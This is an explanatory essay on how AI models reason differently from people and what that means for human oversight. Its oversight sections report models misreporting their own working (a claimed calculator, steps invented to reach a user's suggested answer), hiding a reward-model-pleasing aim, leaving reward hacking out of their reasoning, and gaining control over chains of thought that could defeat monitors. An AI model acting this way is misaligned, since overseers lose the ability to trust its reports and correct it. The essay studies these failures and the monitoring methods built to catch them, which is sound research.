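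Nobody can prove that two spaces don't match by picturing the possible matches one by one. Mathematicians use an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match. For example, a doughnut has a hole and a ball doesn't, so no continuous stretching turns one into the other. The lead paper uses an invariant built from Khovanov homology, which assigns algebraic objects to knots and links. The proof that the model wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, instead uses a count of "nonabelian monopoles", which are solutions to equations that mathematicians adapted from particle physics.

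Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognised the first approach. Kim Morrison, a former research mathematician who works on Lean, had developed its central tool, the lasagna module, with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. It describes a surface inside a four-dimensional space with several balls cut out. The surface meets the edge of each ball in a link, a set of tangled loops, and each ball carries a label from the homology of its link. Morrison has started a project to write this approach in Lean as well.

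Morrison's post explains the idea with a drawing of orange surfaces meeting balls in red links. Such a drawing can show only a lower-dimensional stand-in for the real object, but mathematicians evidently find it useful. The model inherited, as definitions and theorems, a tool that people had developed with the help of pictures like this. This is the clearest case yet for the inheritance claim in advanced mathematics, though nobody has shown what role pictures played in inventing the tool.

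*OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the argument in more detail. The model started with geometry, building its surfaces from pairs of parallel tori (doughnut surfaces) facing in opposite directions. It then used algebra to show that the corresponding elements of the lasagna module are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. The lead paper also proves that one of these exotic spheres with a ball removed still can't fit smoothly inside the ordinary sphere.

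### Proofs about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On September 8, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a singularity in them, a point where the flow becomes infinitely violent in a finite time. The result was checked in Lean and allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published related results for three other fluid equations at almost the same time, also with extensive help from AI.

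Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, explains the strategy behind Alpöge and Buckmaster's proofs, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Write the equation as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the outside force. The construction then goes as follows:

1. Start with a slowly varying flow that solves the equation, so that N(u_lo) = f_lo.
2. Add a small, rapidly varying ripple, giving N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi.
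3. Choose the ripple so that N(u_lo + u_hi) − N(u_lo) is almost zero. The extra force f_hi is then tiny, even if the ripple itself is fairly large.
4. Treat the result as the new starting flow and repeat with a much faster ripple, closer to the moment of blowup.

In the limit, the flow becomes singular while the force stays smooth. In a short post, Tao (2026) adds that the slow part of the flow makes each ripple grow exponentially and become dominant just in time for the next one to start.

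Keeping the force smooth is harder than keeping it small. The wave 0.000001 × sin(1000x) has a height of one millionth and a slope of at most 0.001. But each further derivative is 1,000 times larger, so the second reaches 1 and the third reaches 1,000. For the total force to be smooth, the heights of the extra forces must shrink faster than any power of their frequency grows. People can picture ripples on top of ripples, but a picture cannot show whether the heights shrink fast enough, so they need inequalities to check.

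On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations blow up without any outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes its two stages. First, a computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. The proof then uses perturbation theory to show that an exact solution exists nearby. The repeating pattern is easy to picture, but the certainty of the result comes from bounds on the error.

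### What the style of the proofs reveals

Most of these arguments rely on algebra and inequalities, but the models may still have used something like a picture. Written proofs by mathematicians look much the same, yet Marghetis and Núñez found that graduate students working on a formal proof gestured as if functions moved. Nobody has traced the internal steps by which a model found one of these results. The models may also have learned from images, so the proofs can't show what a text-only system could do.

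The models' results on exotic spheres rule out the simple claim that weak vision or weak mental rotation prevents them from doing geometry. People cannot picture four-dimensional shapes directly either, and they had already developed algebra to use instead. A model's disadvantage should be greatest where people can see the answer and have never needed to write down a method, as with steaming mugs.

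An OpenAI model's results on 372 open problems, released in October, also make it unlikely that models succeed mainly by searching for odd examples. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples among the results, or 21%. Most of the others are general proofs, which must cover every case, including those nobody could draw.

Expert readers have found some AI-assisted arguments hard to follow. Alpöge and Buckmaster called an early draft of theirs "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics" and spent weeks rewriting it. According to Tao, the paper on blowup in the unforced Euler equations, a simpler model of fluids, is now readable. The Navier–Stokes paper follows a clear strategy but still needs rewriting. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, was an enormous Lean file with no paper.

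In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very long one without first having the ideas.

Pictures and gestures probably matter more for the second kind. De Toffoli and Duede cite William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of insight without enough proof. Thurston was known for his visual imagination. His theorem on a large class of these spaces offered a major insight, but critics complained that his published proofs were too incomplete for others to build on. Lean, by contrast, can confirm that an exotic sphere exists without giving anyone an idea of what makes it exotic.

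## What different mechanisms mean for oversight

Oversight is people's ability to understand, check and correct what a model does. Overseers can check a model's results, read what it writes, and examine its internal states. How much it matters that a model reasons differently from people depends on which of these methods they rely on. For example, the proof assistant Lean can confirm a theorem even if nobody follows the model's proof, but most of what models do has no such check.

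### Explaining and computing

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but it had used another method. Models seem to learn to explain sums separately from learning to do them, which would explain the mismatch. A pupil's explanation is usually more accurate because the pupil learned to add by following the steps it describes. Nobody wrote down the method that a model develops in training, so the model has no description of it to imitate.

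Steps a model writes before its answer can be more reliable, because the model can use them to work out the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared one case in which Claude did this with two in which it did not. In the first, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 and wrote that it was taking the square root of 64. Its internal features showed that it did. When the researchers put a wrong answer in the prompt, Claude sometimes wavered but always found that the root of 64 is 8 and finished with the right answer.

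The other two cases involved the cosine of 23423, which Claude cannot work out directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no trace of a calculation, so it seems to have guessed, though they couldn't rule out a hidden calculation. Even a guess can draw on statistics. About 29% of random angles have a cosine within 0.1 of 1 or −1, so a number in those ranges is a sensible guess.

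In the last case, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Internally, Claude divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division made 0.8 less likely. Claude wrote steps that led to whatever answer the user suggested. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 would look reasonable to anyone without a calculator.

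All three chains of thought read like ordinary working. Changing the suggested answer exposed the backward reasoning, and an overseer can run that test without looking inside the model. Tracing features is much slower. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues also chose examples where they already suspected what they would find, and their method couldn't show why Claude paid attention to the user's answer.

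### How far people can monitor written reasoning

Developers often have one model read another's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, calls this method promising but imperfect and warns that it may be fragile. It asks developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing and why.

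OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured monitorability with 13 evaluations of three types. Some add a hint to a problem, and the monitor must tell whether the hint changed the model's answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the model followed. In the rest, the monitor must predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

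*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of positives and clears 80% of negatives scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. Monitors did very poorly on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user, a situation similar to the case of the cosine and the suggested answer.

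Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, but mostly when the monitor could read the model's reasoning as well as its reply. This fits the 36 + 59 example, where Claude also described its method in a reply to a user.

The evaluations can miss unfamiliar methods because, for problems with few solutions, human experts listed the possible routes in advance. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports another limit. On the MonitorBench benchmark, monitorability was lower when an inserted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps in between. Monitoring seems to work best when the model has to write out the information that matters.

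Stronger models can do more reasoning steps in one pass through their layers, so they have less need to write them out. OpenAI tested this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). One factor was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Models with lower perplexity before further training could solve more problems without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect.

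Other changes gave models more control over what they write in their chains of thought, which could help them hide something. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text from other models could increase it. Cheng (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as already having more control than any current model. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow.

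In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasoned less in visible text. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that tests before release showed several of the properties that monitoring relies on getting weaker.

Training can also teach a model to leave out of its reasoning any mention of reward hacking, which is earning a high score by a trick. Cheng quotes the safety report for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes an experiment in which the scoring system could see the model's thoughts. The share of reward hacking cases that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring system could not see the thoughts, the model mentioned its tricks about as often throughout.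 The experiment was small and not part of any released model, but the comparison makes it likely that letting the scoring system see the thoughts caused the increase.

Developers may be able to restore some of a model's lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. This stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade one. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor.

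However, a chain of thought can predict an answer perfectly and still be false. For example, the 0.8 that Claude made up implied its answer of 4. Rewarding informative reasoning should therefore reduce the number of answers that don't follow from the stated reasoning, but it may not stop a model from inventing steps to reach an answer it already has.

### Finding a human picture inside a model

Researchers can search a model's internal states for what its text leaves out, but most of their tools start from human ideas. To train a probe, someone has to label examples, for instance by month or by whether a statement is true. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods mostly find concepts models share with people. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) adds that researchers are biased towards seeing human-like concepts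 in networks.

A probe can also find a humanlike representation that the model doesn't use for the task, such as Llama's arrangement of the months in a circle. Researchers therefore need several checks. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran a useful set of checks on language models from eight families. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied the probe to another model.

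| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common outcome | A probe that has learned only how often models are right | 62.9% accuracy, against 66% for the probe |
| Shuffle the labels | A probe that fits noise | 55% accuracy |
| Compare untrained models | A pattern that comes from the network's design | Untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612) |
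| Remove the information | A pattern that the model does not use | 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed |

The probe did only 3 points better than always guessing, and removing the information it found made little difference. Usama and Chang conclude that models share this information without using it. But the information was about whether the answer would be right, and a model might not need that to produce the answer.

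To decide between two explanations of how a model solves a problem, researchers need an intervention for which the explanations predict different answers, as in the patching experiments on Llama's month questions. The same approach can test whether an overseer has misunderstood the model's method.

Looking inside a model works better when researchers know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to cater to the known biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Those researchers had penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal this aim. A feature for the biases was active on all 100 short messages formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of the same messages without that format.

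One of the biases was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the chance that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The model's training text had described these biases in human terms, so there was a recognisable concept to find. Researchers can learn little from this success about how to find an aim that nobody had described.

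### Predicting the wrong failures

A tester with the wrong idea of how a model works will look for its mistakes in the wrong places. For example, a tester who believes that GPT-J carries when it adds may check only sums whose last digits add up to ten or more, which covers 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. GPT-J's errors are not concentrated in those sums, and if they were spread evenly, the tester would miss 55% of them. Similarly, a tester who thinks Llama answers calendar questions by stepping around a wheel may choose questions with long intervals and miss that Llama starts making mistakes when the count passes December.

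People may also generalise from a model's successes as they would from a human expert's. A person who could prove theorems about four-dimensional shapes could also tell which coffee mugs in a photograph are steaming. A strong model may fail at this, so its success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it reads photographs.

One remedy is to test the overseers. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes judging people's understanding of a model's concept by how well they apply it to new examples. For example, a model that has learned an unfamiliar chess strategy could show a player positions that illustrate it and then quiz them. Overseers could take a similar test on a model's failures. After reading an account of how the model adds, they would predict which sums it will get wrong and what answers it will give. An overseer who knows about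 GPT-J's circles should expect answers that are off by exactly ten, whether or not the sum involves carrying.

### Checking results without sharing the method

A proof checker avoids these problems because its result doesn't depend on how the proof was found. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. This doesn't require picturing a sphere or a fluid, so the same rules apply to a proof by a model with strange internal methods and to one by a mathematician who used gestures to work it out.

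People still have to understand what the checked statement means, and their intuitions can mislead them. Someone who thinks of division as walking knows that dividing by zero makes no sense, but Lean's standard mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, which keeps the rules simple. One can therefore prove in Lean that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, because x = 0 does. The proof is correct, but a reader who assumed the ordinary definition would misunderstand the theorem.

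Readers also have to notice what a theorem assumes, such as the outside force in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations. Checking a theorem also doesn't verify every argument for it. Lean verified that exotic spheres exist, but it did not verify the lead paper's argument for that result.

Much other work lacks a check of this kind:

- **Physics.** Experiments can test a prediction, but an argument may reach the right number for a bad reason. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* uses difficult physics questions to test how well one model can inspect another's reasoning.
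- **Software.** Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A formal proof can cover every case, but only if someone can state exactly what the program should do.
- **Medicine.** A patient's recovery doesn't show that the doctor asked the best question.
- **Agents.** A model that carries out tasks on its own may take thousands of actions that look harmless one by one. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, say that watching only a model's actions gives a basic level of protection where harmful actions are obvious.

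A medical example shows how internal evidence could help when nobody can check the result directly. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a description of a pregnant woman with abdominal pain and high blood pressure and asked what other symptom to check for. Claude suggested disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

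This looks like the reasoning a doctor would use, but the case was a textbook one. In another, Claude sensibly asked a man with heart symptoms about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had weighed how likely the pain was under each diagnosis. An overseer who can't check the result may be tempted to trust reasoning because it sounds like their own, which the invented cosine shows is unsafe.

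Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the current basis for oversight is likely to weaken unless developers act. They consider methods for examining internal states promising but not yet mature enough to replace what may be lost.

### Whether capable systems think alike

Oversight would be easier if all capable systems ended up with similar concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason to expect convergence is that fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks. If the hypothesis is true, tools for reading one model should work on others. If human minds have converged on the same model of reality, people should be able to recognise the concepts those tools find.

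Huh and colleagues supported the idea by comparing vision models with language models. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 captioned photographs. For each one, the researcher finds the ten other photographs that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to its caption. The score is the average share of the ten that match. Two unrelated models would score about 1%, because each set of ten comes from 999 others. Larger models tended to score higher.

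Some of that trend came from how researchers measured similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many other measures give higher scores to models with longer hidden states, even when the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. For models with 32 and 40 layers, that means 1,280 chances to find a high score by luck.

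Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the pairs, so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of points. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers drew the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then counted how many links two models had in common. Larger models shared more links, even after the same correction. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, the agreement weakened and the trend with size flattened. On this evidence,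 models converge on which things are related and much less on the exact geometry. Models' number lines fit this description, since most run in order but squeeze large numbers together to different degrees.

Similar representations need not lead to similar reasoning. Usama and Chang scored the similarity of models' hidden states from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be right, and 0.274 in later layers. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure gives inflated scores, which may be why untrained models scored high. But both averages come from the same pairs of models, so model size cannot explain the drop.

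The models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong than on those most got right, except in mathematics. Usama and Chang guessed, after seeing the results, that successful models end up alike there because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. There seem to be at least two, since GPT-J uses circles and Claude uses a table of last digits.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) adds a little support for convergence. It recovers a shared geometry from different people's brain activity without using a model's representations to define it. But people resemble one another in many ways, so this is weak evidence that a model would share their geometry. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similar patterns may reflect chance correlations and don't establish what the patterns represent. It suggests looking at what a system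 does with a representation, much as interventions do.

### Alien concepts and concepts from the body

The opposing view expects capable systems to have concepts that people lack. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines an alien concept as one that a model has but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Interpretability research depends on the hope that few such concepts matter to what models do. Pierucci and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief scientist used the phrase "alien mind" mainly for how AI originates and what it can do. An AI that is alien in those ways could still have concepts that people understand.

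Pierucci and colleagues argue for alien concepts partly by counting. The possible descriptions in human language are infinite, but they can be put in a numbered list. The possible distinctions among the states of an idealised network, whose values vary continuously, are too numerous for any list, so some must have no description. But the same is true of the positions of a dial, so the argument doesn't show that a model uses any of the distinctions that have no description. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this is a question for experiments, and point out that researchers could locate and manipulate such a representation before anyone understood it.

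The mechanisms described so far are strange but not alien in this sense. Nobody adds by turning four circles at once, but school trigonometry describes the method, and people worked out how Claude counts characters along a rippled curve. These examples are encouraging, but researchers can publish only the explanations they find. Lindsey and colleagues found no satisfying explanation for most of the prompts they tried. The model's processing of those prompts could involve either ordinary concepts combined in complicated ways or concepts that no human has. Experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how common non-human concepts are and how much they matter.

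Concepts that come from the body raise nearly the opposite problem, because people have something that the model may lack. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* distinguishes concepts that people lack from concepts that models lack, and suggests inventing new words for both. When a word is missing, an overseer at least knows there is something to learn. But people and models both already use words like "heavy" and "off balance", so an overseer can easily assume that they also share the concepts. Models' ratings of words match people's least on bodily movement, so this assumption is riskiest there.

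The risk is smaller when a task depends mostly on relations, as arithmetic does, because text conveys relations well and You et al. find that models tend to have them in common. Advice on lifting a patient without hurting one's back also depends on how strain feels, and a model can describe the steps in the right order without any sense of when the movement starts to go wrong.
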